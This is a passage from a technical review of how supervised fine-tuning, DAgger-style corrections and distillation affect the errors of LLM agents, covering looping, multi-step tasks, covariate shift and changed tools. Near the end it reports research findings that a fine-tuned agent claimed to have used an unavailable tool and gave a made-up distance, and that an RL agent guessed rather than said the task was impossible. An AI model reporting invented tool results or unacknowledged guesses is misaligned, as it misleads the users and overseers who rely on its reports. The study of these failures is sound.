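Runs with ten repeated commands failed 89 per cent of the time. To test whether repetition caused the failures, Yang and colleagues changed the harness to warn the agent after four file views or six other commands of one kind in a row. If the agent persisted, the harness sampled its next action up to ten times until it got a different command. Repetition fell sharply, but the share of tasks solved also fell slightly, from 40.2 to 38.4 per cent. They suggest that the model may repeat commands because the task is too hard for it. The experiment supports this, although the commands the agent was forced to switch to weren't necessarily useful. An agent that had learned what to do instead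 of repeating itself might benefit more.

In *MobileWeave*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to operate phone apps from screenshots, using 1,332 successful runs by a larger Qwen model. The trained agent often repeated an action while the screen stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to their filter, which discarded every run in which the larger model stalled, so the training data had no examples of resuming a task after a stall.

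To fill the gap, they let the trained agent attempt tasks that its teacher had failed. Whenever the agent looped, a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, diagnosed the cause, took one action and handed back control. They added the runs that then succeeded to the original data for a second round of training. On MobileGym, whose 256 tasks use the same simulated apps as the training, the number of looping runs fell from 95 to 75 and the success rate rose from 40.8 to 44.3 per cent. On two benchmarks with unfamiliar apps, the number of looping runs fell by 31 and 44 per cent.

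The filter is a plausible cause of the looping, but the experiment doesn't prove it. There are no loop counts from before the first round of training, so we can't tell whether that round made looping worse. The second round also used a stronger teacher and harder tasks, either of which could have raised the success rate.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from FireAct's, compares remedies most directly. Under its much stricter definition, a run loops if the agent repeats an earlier call even once and gets the same result. Its main tests used CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks take many tool calls, with a harness that summarized the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens.

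| Qwen3-8B on 300 tasks | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Untrained, harness blocks exact repeats | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| SFT on solved runs | 42.7% | 21.3% | 10.6 |
| Preference training on its own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

Summarizing the history caused many of the loops. With the full history in its context, the untrained model looped in only 29.0 per cent of runs. In a separate test, the researchers took 300 histories and either kept or removed the record of the latest call. The model repeated that call 3.3 per cent of the time with the record present and 48.8 per cent with it removed. But lost records don't explain all the repeated calls, because in a quarter of the summarized runs the model repeated a call that was still recorded verbatim in its context.

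Preference training works on this second problem by showing the model a bad action and a better one for the same situation. Suppose the kettle agent lists Ms Duarte's orders twice, gets the same list, and then reads the refund policy. The second listing becomes the rejected action $y^-$, the policy call becomes the preferred action $y^+$, and $x$ is the history just before the repeat. The method, called direct preference optimization, minimizes

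$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the policy call becomes more likely relative to the repeated listing. The SFT loss has no term for an action to avoid. Nor does the method need a teacher or a check of the outcome, since both actions come from the agent's own run, which may have failed. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each repeat also worked, though less well, cutting the loop rate to 15.0 per cent.

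The four studies' results are more consistent than they first appear. The two studies that measured the model before SFT found that SFT on successful runs usually reduces looping but leaves a good deal of it. The other two measured the looping that remained after this training. None of the four shows that it generally makes an agent loop more. The rates differ so much partly because one study counts a single repeated call as a loop, while another counts only ten similar commands in a row. SFT probably leaves so many loops because successful runs contain few stalls, so the model gets little practice at moving on from one instead of repeating itself.

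The effect of loops on success is less certain. In *DeLoop*, Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning failed 85 per cent of its looping runs and 68 per cent of the others. If loops had caused that whole difference, removing them from half of all runs should have raised success by about 9 points, but it rose by only 0.8. For this model, as for Yang and colleagues' agent, loops seem to be mostly a symptom of failure, though they also waste steps. The same method raised success by about 7 points for both the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3. These larger models may have made good use of the steps that loops had wasted, but the preference pairs may also have taught them more than how to avoid repeating a call.

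### Losing the thread between parts of a task

An agent can perform every part of a task reliably and still fail at the whole task. He and colleagues trained one version of their phone agent only on single functions, such as looking up a meeting or creating a note, then tested it on 253 tasks made up entirely of functions it could already perform. It succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time on 42 of these tasks.

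They continued the agent's training in two ways, each with 200 additional runs. One set used tasks that combined several independent goals. The other used tasks whose goals depended on each other, so that the agent had to copy a value it had found earlier or edit an object it had just created. Success on the 42 tasks rose to 40.8 per cent after training on independent goals and 60.1 per cent after training on linked ones. With eight attempts at each task, the main types of failure changed as follows.

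| Failed runs on the 42 tasks | Single functions only | Plus independent goals | Plus linked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out part of the task | 60 | 12 | 13 |
| Acted on the wrong object | 75 | 60 | 30 |
| Carried over the wrong value | 38 | 33 | 20 |
| Finished one part but never reached the next | 126 | 86 | 69 |

Practice with any multi-part task stopped the agent from leaving parts out. Linked tasks did much more to help it choose the right object, such as refunding the order found two steps earlier in the kettle example. Getting from one part to the next was still the main difficulty, causing about half of the remaining failures. Because the researchers picked the 42 tasks that the agent had failed, better luck alone might produce some improvement. Luck would help both versions equally, so the difference between the two types of training is more reliable than the improvement itself.

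An agent trained on short runs may fail on long ones, because its training data can cover every tool and every type of call without showing how to use earlier results in later calls.

### Gains and losses on other tasks

Some improvements carry over to apps that did not appear in the training. On MobileWorld, a benchmark made up of such apps, He and colleagues compared the untrained 8B model with their final agent, which had both rounds of training. Failed runs fell from 210 to 166 out of 234, so the final agent still failed about 70 per cent of the time. A language model sorted the failures into five types, and none became more common. Failures to identify the right element on the screen fell from 77 to 56, and failures to find the right function fell from 32 to 23.

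Other improvements depended on how closely the new task resembled the training task. After FireAct trained Llama-2-7B on HotpotQA, the model's score rose from 11.2 to 35.2 per cent on Bamboogle, another set of questions that require several facts. On StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions, its score fell from 59.0 to 52.0 per cent. Fine-tuned agents usually run without the worked examples that prompted agents receive, but Chen and colleagues supplied them both before and after training, so missing examples don't explain the drop.

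Training can also introduce habits that suit only the training data. Yang and colleagues read some of their agent's runs in programming languages other than Python and found edits that looked like Python, even though the agent had just opened files in the other language. They offer this as a working hypothesis from spot checks, and the overall success rate in those languages didn't fall. But a prompted agent with no special training in Python should be less likely to make this mistake.

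These comparisons mostly use the same kinds of tools and the same harness in training and testing, and their tasks require the agent to act. They therefore would not reveal errors that appear only when the tools or harness change, or whether an agent had become worse at declining requests.

### Training all the weights or only a few

A fine-tuned agent's errors might also depend on how many weights its builder changes. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction to some of the tables of numbers that make up the model. For one table $W$, the result is

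$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables, $r$ is their width and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 16$, the value that Ouajdi and colleagues used, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many.

The evidence doesn't consistently favour either full fine-tuning or LoRA. In FireAct, full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B scored 30.2 per cent and LoRA 26.2, a gap that could be due to chance with 500 questions. LoRA needed one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, while full fine-tuning needed four with 80 gigabytes each. Pan and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a model to choose the best of eight attempted repairs. The chosen repair was correct 29.8 per cent of the time with LoRA and 27.2 per cent with full fine-tuning. They suggest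 that LoRA may have acted as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. That would help most when the training set is small. But their model judged finished runs rather than carrying out tasks, and neither study broke the results down by type of error. A builder can reasonably choose LoRA because it needs less hardware, but it isn't known to prevent particular mistakes.

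### Changes by type of error

| Error | Change after SFT | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing tools | Falls to almost zero, but written reasoning alone achieves most or all of this | Moderate: two small models in one study, with test tasks built like the training tasks |
| Malformed calls | Disappear at 4B; already absent at 9B with reasoning on | Moderate: same study, and the rates were low to begin with |
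| Failing after an empty or irrelevant search | Becomes less common | Moderate: a large effect, but from one 2023 study of very short tasks |
| Repeating actions | Usually falls, but often remains common | Fairly strong: two before-and-after studies, with models from 7B to 32B |
| Not reaching a final answer | Falls if training covers calls and answers; rises sharply at 9B if it also covers reasoning written afterwards | Moderate: clear differences in one study |
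| Wrong figures in the final answer | Little clear change | Weak: the scoring penalizes correct figures in a different order |
| Leaving out part of a task | Falls sharply after practice with multi-part tasks | Moderate: one study of 42 selected tasks |
| Using the wrong object or value from an earlier step | Falls most after practice with linked goals | Moderate: same 42 tasks |
| Errors on tasks unlike the training data | Mixed: fewer in unfamiliar phone apps, little change in other programming languages, more on yes-or-no questions | Moderate for success rates, weak for particular errors such as Python-like edits |

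## Why can an agent trained on expert runs go astray on its own?

Long before language agents existed, researchers training robots and self-driving cars struggled with covariate shift, the gap between the situations a student sees in training and those its own actions lead to. They use the term "behaviour cloning" for supervised training on an expert's recorded actions. SFT on expert runs is behaviour cloning in which the student is a language model and the expert is usually a stronger one.

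Suppose the student in the kettle task mistakenly writes that the broken kettle is the one in order 6120. If the teacher never made this mistake, no training example contains it, so we can't use a low training loss to predict what the student will do next. Its next action may be worse than usual and take it further from the training data, so one mistake can lead to many.

### The worst case

Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the student chooses a wrong action at any step, given a context the expert would have reached. The student stays in such contexts until its first error, so the chance that this error comes at step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case it never finds its way back, and it loses step $t$ and every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ steps in a task of length $T$. The expected number of lost steps is then

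$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1) \;=\; \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

When errors are rare, the two sides are nearly equal, so the loss grows with the square of the length. If each error caused loss only on the step where it happened, the expected loss would be $\epsilon T$.

| Steps, with 1 error per 1,000 | Chance of any error | Steps lost if each error costs one | Steps lost if an error spoils the rest |
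|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 500 | 39.4% | 0.5 | 107 |

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors compound in this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the limit as $T^2\epsilon$, or 10 steps in the 100-step example. It also cites a sequence-prediction problem in which an error rate of one in a thousand produces about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps, so quadratic growth can happen.

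This worst case assumes that the student never recovers, which is too pessimistic for many tasks. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, mostly by prompted agents, about 30 per cent of those with a mistake still succeeded. Ross and colleagues account for recovery with $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. A student that errs at rate $\epsilon$ in the contexts it reaches itself loses at most $uT\epsilon$. If no mistake loses more than three steps, the bound for a 100-step task at $\epsilon = 0.001$ is 0.3 steps. Opening the wrong customer's record loses a step or two, but refunding the wrong order may make the whole task fail if no tool can reverse a refund.

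The quadratic result also counts lost steps, whereas most agent tests score only the final outcome. A failed run then loses one point however early it went wrong, so the expected loss can't exceed the chance of making any error. That chance slightly less than doubles, from 9.5 to 18.1 per cent, when the task doubles from 100 to 200 steps. For agents scored this way, it is misleading to say that imitation errors grow with the square of the task's length, though wasted calls or unwanted changes the agent leaves behind may still grow that way.

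### Does cloning have to get worse with length?

The derivation takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study how many expert runs it takes to make errors rare, and their results are much more favorable to behavior cloning.

Their analysis uses the log loss, which is the ordinary SFT loss. Added up over a run, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to everything the expert did. Minimizing it therefore fits whole runs as well as single steps. Until their first disagreement, a student and an expert that start in the same situation follow the same path. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, and the student's own contexts bring no extra penalty. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same context, Foster and colleagues prove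 that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The left side is the expert's expected reward minus the student's. $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $n$ is the number of expert runs, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the student could learn. The length of the task doesn't appear.

This requires that neither the total reward nor the set of possible policies grow with task length, and that the set include the expert's own policy. If the expert acts partly at random, as language models usually do, the gap between student and expert shrinks only with the square root of the number of expert runs $n$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Under these conditions, methods that let the student act and ask the expert for corrections have no general advantage over cloning.

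The experimental results were mostly consistent with this. The student's shortfall did not increase significantly with the horizon for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but it did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute that growth to the expert, which had to become more complex to handle longer sequences.

Language agents meet only some of the theorem's conditions. A transformer uses the same weights at every step, which keeps the set of policies fixed, and a test with one final score caps the reward at 1. But for a model with billions of weights, $\log|\Pi|$ is far larger than the few thousand runs used for training, so the bound, taken literally, guarantees very little. Pretraining must help a great deal in a way the theorem doesn't describe.

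The last requirement is the least likely to be met. Builders usually train a small student because it is cheaper than its teacher, and a model with 7 billion weights may not be able to reproduce everything a leading model does. Sometimes the teacher also has information the student lacks. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, gave only the teacher a guide to each task.

### A student that can't copy its expert

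Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this situation and name the distillation of a strong teacher into a weaker student as an example. They measure how far apart two distributions over whole runs are with the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$, which is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the best policy that the student could represent lies within $\epsilon^2$ of the expert, where $\epsilon$ now stands for this unavoidable misfit. Training on the log loss may nevertheless select a policy $\hat\pi$ with

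$$D^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \;\ge\; c\,\min(1, \epsilon^2 T)$$

for some constant $c$. A misfit of 0.001 could become one of the order of 0.1 over 100 steps, and more expert runs would not remove it.

Training with log loss can cause an agent to go astray because the loss is very high when the agent gives almost no probability to an action the expert took. Training may then produce a policy that is slightly wrong at every step rather than one that matches the expert in nearly all runs and fails badly in a few.

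The barrier applies to any objective that adds up a loss for each step, including those used by interactive methods. One estimator avoids the growth, but it needs an impractical kind of optimization. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that, for one simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can do much better under a standard cryptographic assumption. These are worst-case results, and they depend on how one measures misfit. Foster and colleagues recover a guarantee that doesn't depend on length by using a stricter measure, which gives more weight to expert behaviour to which the student assigns almost no probability.

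In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) suggest that a student's inability to copy the expert exactly is a more fundamental cause of failure than a shortage of data. In their simulated robot tasks, experts could read the simulator's full state, while students saw only the last three observations. As the horizon rose from 50 to 450 steps, students trained to imitate expert runs fell much further short of the experts, even after adjustment for the larger rewards in longer runs. The gap grew less for students trained with expert corrections. Song and colleagues point to the poor fit because Foster's team had found little such growth in similar tasks when student and expert shared the same design.

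That comparison draws on two papers with different set-ups, and Song's team trained with squared error instead of log loss. The suggestion is still the more plausible one for language agents, because the student is nearly always weaker than its teacher. If it is right, collecting more expert runs won't fully solve the problem.

### Measuring the shift in coding agents

Yang and colleagues trained agents to repair software by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *SWE-smith*. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) used the 7B and 32B versions of that agent to measure how far a student drifts from its teacher. They took 10 repair tasks and ran each model 50 times. At every turn, an embedding model converted the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers representing its content. The researchers then compared the distribution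 of these lists in the student's runs with the distribution in Claude's.

The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, then rose sharply until turn 30 and more slowly after that. Two random groups of Claude's own runs stayed close together, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the distance.

This is direct evidence that the students reach different contexts from their teacher even after training to imitate it, but weaker evidence that the difference does harm. Each point represents the entire history, so an early detour still adds to the distance after the agent has returned to a sensible path. Late turns also exist only in long runs, which agents in trouble tend to produce. A student that finds the bug by another route would also count as having drifted.

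Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, let a 4B student attempt 100 tasks and compared its token probabilities with the teacher's in the contexts the student reached. Early in supervised fine-tuning on expert runs, the average divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, but with more training it rose to about 0.126. The divergence stayed near 0.10 in a student that also trained on its own contexts. The rise is small, but it would be expected if more training on the teacher's contexts does little to help the student in its own.

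### DAgger

The standard remedy is to let the student act, then ask the expert what the student should have done. Ross and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this called DAgger (dataset aggregation).

1. Record runs by the expert and train a first student on them.
2. Let the current student attempt the task, and save every context it reaches. In early rounds the expert may take some of the turns, so that a weak student doesn't spend whole runs lost.
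3. Ask the expert for the action it would take in each saved context.
4. Add these pairs of context and action to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. Train the next student on the whole collection and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the student that does best on a validation test.

Suppose the student in the kettle example has settled on order 6120 and read the 30-day rule. In that context, the expert would go back to order 7731. Pairing the context with the expert's answer shows the student how to recover from a mistake, which an expert run without mistakes can't do.

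With enough rounds, some student in the sequence loses at most about $uT\epsilon$ steps, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the contexts collected. This bound grows linearly with the task's length if mistakes are easy to repair, but quadratically again if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, because $u$ is then about as large as $T$. The proof also assumes a mathematically convenient loss that large neural networks don't have, so the evidence for using DAgger on language agents has to come from experiments.

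### Letting the teacher take over

In DAgger, the expert suggests one action at a time, so there is no way to test whether its advice would have led to success. Lauffer and colleagues make a test possible by having the expert finish the task. The student begins a run, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the harness hands control to the expert without telling it that another model wrote the earlier steps. The researchers keep the run if the repaired software passes its tests, and train the student only on the expert's part. In one of these on-policy expert corrections, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took over and found and fixed it.

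Their larger student was a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 32 billion parameters, already trained on 2,000 of Claude's runs. It solved 31.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Training on a further 2,000 ordinary expert runs raised this to 34.4 per cent. Training instead on a mixture of 961 corrected and 961 ordinary runs raised it to 39.0 per cent, compared with 36.0 per cent for 3,000 ordinary runs. A 7B student with a 32B teacher improved from 13.3 to 17 per cent on the smaller SWE-bench Lite.

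The gain depended as much on the details of the training recipe as on the corrections. When the 32B model was also trained on the student's part of each run, it scored 31.8 per cent and lost almost all of the gain. A filter removed runs with long repetitions, even though they had passed the software tests. Without that filter, the 32B model scored 36.4 per cent and the 7B model fell below its starting point.

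Lauffer and colleagues also report that agents learn more from later handovers. The scores were 31.0, 32.4 and 32.6 per cent for early, middle and late handovers. The highest and lowest scores differ by eight tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance.

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, object that once the teacher takes over, the rest of the run is again the teacher's. The criticism is fair, because only the teacher's first few actions respond to the student's mistakes, and many of the later ones could have come from an ordinary expert run. This may help explain why the corrections did little to reduce loops. Among runs that ended without a submitted repair, a language-model judge attributed 54 per cent to loops after training with corrections and 50 per cent after training on 3,000 ordinary runs.

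### A teacher's answer at every turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the student's share of turns grows as training proceeds. The teacher, a Qwen3-Coder model with 30 billion parameters, supplies an action for every context, even when the student acts. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and all methods ran in the same harness. The researchers tested on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks they could set up.

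| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat SFT by 4.4 points with the smaller student and 6.4 with the larger one, or about 20 and 30 tasks. The method in the fourth row resembles Lauffer's handovers, but here the student also trains on the teacher's answers for the student's part of the run. Its smaller gains fit the criticism that much of a handover run takes place in situations the teacher's actions led to.

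The improvement came from reducing only some kinds of error. According to a language-model judge, repairs by the 4B model that failed with a syntax or runtime error fell from about 15 per cent of all tasks after SFT to 11 per cent after DAgger, and changes to the wrong file fell from 18 to 14 per cent. Repairs that ran but were wrong rose slightly, from 42 to 45 per cent. Correcting the student in its own contexts seems to have made it more careful, but not much better at working out what the software should do.

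On-policy distillation, the third row, has the student write the entire run. The teacher then scores the student's tokens by how likely it would have been to write them. In context $c$, training makes the following quantity small, where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_e$ the teacher:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_e) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid c)}{\pi_e(a \mid c)}$$

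This method gives the student feedback on every token, in contexts it reaches itself. But a weak student spends its early runs in hopeless situations, so it learns little from the teacher's scores about finishing a task. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student solved 13 of 100 test tasks with this method and 20 with DAgger.

### Mistakes that the student could still repair

Another weakness of the formula is that it weights each action by the probability the student gives it, so an action the student almost never takes has almost no influence on training. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from MobileWeave's, found that this prevents students from learning to recover.

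One study used ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, where a program can compute the shortest way to finish a task from any situation. A pivotal mistake is an action that makes that path longer or the task impossible. Three Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters failed a total of 262 runs, and 59 per cent of these contained a pivotal mistake. The first one typically came between turns 8 and 12 of a possible 30.

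The researchers then replayed 72 of the 8B model's failures from the mistake onward. With no help, the model succeeded 8 per cent of the time. Replacing the mistake with the right action raised this to 59 per cent, and leaving the mistake in place but choosing the model's next two actions raised it to 58 per cent. Help at a later turn raised it only to 17 per cent. In the earlier bound, $u$ is small here because most of the mistakes were easy to repair, even though the model didn't repair them. Household tasks make this result more likely, since an agent that has picked up a tomato instead of an egg can put it down again.

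A version of on-policy distillation in which a better-informed copy of the model acts as teacher cut the overall failure rate from 79 to 56 per cent, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51 to 49 per cent of tasks. At the turns where these mistakes occurred, training reduced the typical probability of the original wrong action from 0.999 to less than 0.00001. The right action still had a probability below 1 per cent at every one of these turns, so the student had mostly switched to other wrong actions.

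PivotOPD adds examples that expert runs lack. A larger model reads each finished run, picks out turns that may have gone wrong, and suggests a better action for each, along with the actions to take just after the mistake. A copy of the student receives the suggested action as a hint and writes a response that leads to it. The student then trains on that response without seeing the hint. Because the response comes from the hinted copy, the student can learn an action it would rarely have tried. This process runs alongside ordinary RL.

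On ALFWorld, the method brought a 1.7B Qwen3 student to 73.7 per cent, compared with 68.2 for the best of 13 other training methods. An 8B student reached 93.0 per cent, compared with 90.8. The method also raised the SWE-bench Verified score of an NVIDIA Nemotron model that had already had supervised fine-tuning by 3.2 points, while standard on-policy distillation raised it by 0.2.

None of the 13 baselines was plain SFT on expert runs, so these margins don't measure how much the method gains over cloning. Recovery practice doesn't account for most of the result on ALFWorld, since a version that only learned to avoid pivotal mistakes scored 72.5 per cent with the smaller student. It made a much larger difference in WebShop, the simulated shop, where it raised the best validation score by 21.5 points.

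### Teacher calls and resettable environments

| Method | Work for the teacher | What the environment must allow |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert runs | Completes each task once; any number of students can reuse the run | A fresh start for each teacher run |
| On-policy expert corrections | Completes each run after the handover | A fresh start for each run, and a change of model partway |
| DAgger | Names an action at every turn, in every round | Fresh starts for new student runs in every round |
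| On-policy distillation | Scores every token the student writes | Fresh starts for new student runs throughout training |
| PivotOPD | Reads each run, then names actions at and after suspected mistakes | The same, plus replaying a run up to a mistake if the student practises more than one recovery step |

A DAgger run of 40 turns needs 40 answers from the teacher, about as many as an expert run of the same length. But the teacher has to do more work overall, because corrections fit the mistakes of one student at one stage and go out of date as it improves, while public collections of expert runs can be reused for many students. Some corrected runs also fail and are discarded. Lauffer's team kept 62 per cent of corrected runs on their first set of tasks, but only 12 per cent on a harder set.

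On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for each token. The companies behind closed models generally don't provide these probabilities, which can be a bigger obstacle than price. DAgger, handovers and PivotOPD need only the text of the teacher's answers.

Ishmam and Marino also use text alone, and they don't rerun the task. Their teacher finds the first mistake in a student's failed web run and rewrites the student's reasoning, notes and actions from that step on, in the student's style. On TimeWarp, a benchmark of web tasks, students trained this way scored 5.5 to 10.7 points higher than those trained with cloning, RL or other editing methods. The later pages in the run still result from the student's original mistake, so the teacher never sees the pages its first correction would have led to.

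All of these remedies need an environment where a half-trained student can make mistakes. A software repository in a container or a simulated kitchen can be reset thousands of times. The online shop would have to build a copy of its order system, with invented customers and refunds that move no money, before it could let a student refund the wrong kettle and learn from the correction.

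## What happens to a fine-tuned agent when its tools or their replies change?

Even a faithful copy of the shop's order system goes out of date. The shop may rename `issue_refund`, or an outage may make the order database return nothing. The new tool descriptions go into the agent's prompt, but a fine-tuned agent was also trained on thousands of calls to the old tools, and what it learned from them can conflict with the new descriptions.

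Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this conflict in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They built a sandbox with 12 tools for looking up information about places in Beijing, such as a ticket price or the phone number for a set of map coordinates. They replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings so the model couldn't answer from memory. They trained one copy of the model with 800 steps of SFT and another with 280 steps of RL, both on 6,050 tasks. The tasks take one to six steps, which is short by the standards of coding agents.

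The researchers then changed the tools and ran 880 new tasks. They made most of the changes to each of three tools in turn, and the table gives the average for those tests.

| Change | Example | Untrained | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| New name, same meaning | `search_map_coordinates` becomes `lookup_location_latlong` | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Familiar name, new description | The distance tool now returns only the distance from Beijing to Shanghai, and a new tool does its old job | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
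| Random name | `search_map_coordinates` becomes `Tool_c3d8` | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Empty reply | The tool returns nothing, but a spare tool works | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Error reply | The tool reports that it is unavailable, but a spare tool works | 22.2% | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| Redirection | The error message names the tool to use instead | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Reversed dependencies | A phone number used to lead to a name, and now the name leads to the phone number | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |
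| New domain | The same chains of lookups, but for medical registration | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |

### Does the trained agent still do better?

After 800 steps, the SFT agent still beat the untrained model on every test in the table, by 19 to 51 points. For these tasks, a builder would be better off with the trained agent even after the tools change.

The trained agent started from a higher score, though. In their summary, Lv and colleagues report each change as a percentage of the model's own score with unchanged tools. On the hardest version of the familiar-name test, which involves adult ticket prices, the SFT agent fell from 82.3 to 40.8 per cent, a loss of about 41 points, or 50.4 per cent of its original score. The untrained model fell from 29.3 to 20.6 per cent, a loss of about 9 points, or 29.8 per cent of its original score.

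Most of the tests changed a single tool that many tasks never used, so accuracy must have fallen by more than the average on the tasks that did need it.

With reversed dependencies, the trained agent solved 13 to 17 per cent of tasks after 200, 400 and 600 training steps, fewer than the untrained model's 20 per cent. Its score jumped to 40 per cent at 800 steps, and the researchers do not explain why.

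They conclude that robustness declines as training continues. Their figures support this for the RL agent on the familiar-name test, where it lost 7 to 18 per cent of its score after 40 steps and 20 to 30 per cent after 280. But the SFT agent lost less of its score on the ticket-price version after more training, 68 per cent after 200 steps and 50 per cent after 800.

### Relying on the name

Lv and colleagues attribute the SFT agent's trouble with changed tools to "symbolic anchoring", meaning that it picks tools by their familiar names without checking their current descriptions. In the familiar-name test, which supports this explanation, the SFT agent called the retired tool at rates of 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the tool, compared with 2 to 8 per cent for the untrained model. Training made this error more common, even though the agent solved more tasks overall.

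The agent relies only partly on tool names. When a random name replaced a familiar one, it still solved 65 per cent of tasks, which it could hardly have done without reading the tool descriptions. It seems to skip the descriptions only when it recognizes the name.

A fine-tuned agent can also calculate with an old rule after stating the new one correctly. In one test, the description of a ticket-price tool was changed so that the discounted price was 0.1 times the original. The SFT agent received a discounted price of 18.8 and correctly wrote that it should divide by 0.1. It then gave 94, the result of dividing by 0.2, which was the factor for child tickets in its training. Across the two tools tested this way, the SFT agent solved 73 per cent of tasks, while the RL agent solved 92 per cent, no lower than usual.

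### Treating every reply as a success

The SFT agent also did badly when it had to change course in response to a tool's reply. Lv and colleagues scored how quickly agents did this, with 1 for an immediate change and lower scores for repeating the invalid call. When an error message named a replacement tool, the untrained model scored between 0.72 and 1.00, and the SFT agent between 0.12 and 0.32. When the message gave a new parameter value, the untrained model scored at least 0.65 and the SFT agent at most 0.04. The SFT agent's runs were hardly any longer than usual, so it probably never made the corrected call, rather than making it after many repeats of the bad one.

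This is the clearest loss in the study. Before SFT, the model followed such instructions well but was poor at the rest of the task. SFT made it worse at following them and better at the rest.

The researchers suggest that clean training runs cause this failure. If every reply in the training data confirms the action before it, the model can reproduce the next action while making little use of the reply. This explanation fits the results of FireAct's faulty-search test, since FireAct's training runs probably included failed searches. But the agent doesn't always ignore replies. In one run, the distance tool reported that it now required mode 3. The SFT agent repeated this correctly but took it to mean that the two places had swapped roles, and looked up a phone number.

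### Noticing the error and answering anyway

In the fatal-error test, a necessary tool failed and no other tool could replace it, so the right response was to say that the task could not be solved. The untrained model did this in 12.2 per cent of cases and the SFT agent in 0.2 per cent. In one run, the distance tool was unavailable, but the SFT agent claimed to have used it and reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres.

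The RL agent also rarely refused, but it failed differently. Given the same message, it acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, proposed assuming a distance of about 10,000 metres, and gave that as its answer. In another run, it did refuse.

Lv and colleagues blame the reward, in which correctness counted for 0.8 and format for 0.2. Every training task had an answer, so a well-formatted refusal could score only 0.2, while a well-formatted guess with probability $p$ of being right scored $0.2 + 0.8p$ on average. Guessing therefore never scored worse than refusing, which supports their explanation. But the reward can't be the whole cause, since the untrained model also answered most of the impossible tasks.

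The shop might catch the RL agent's failure more easily, because a check of its reasoning could find the statement that a tool had failed. The SFT agent made no such statement.

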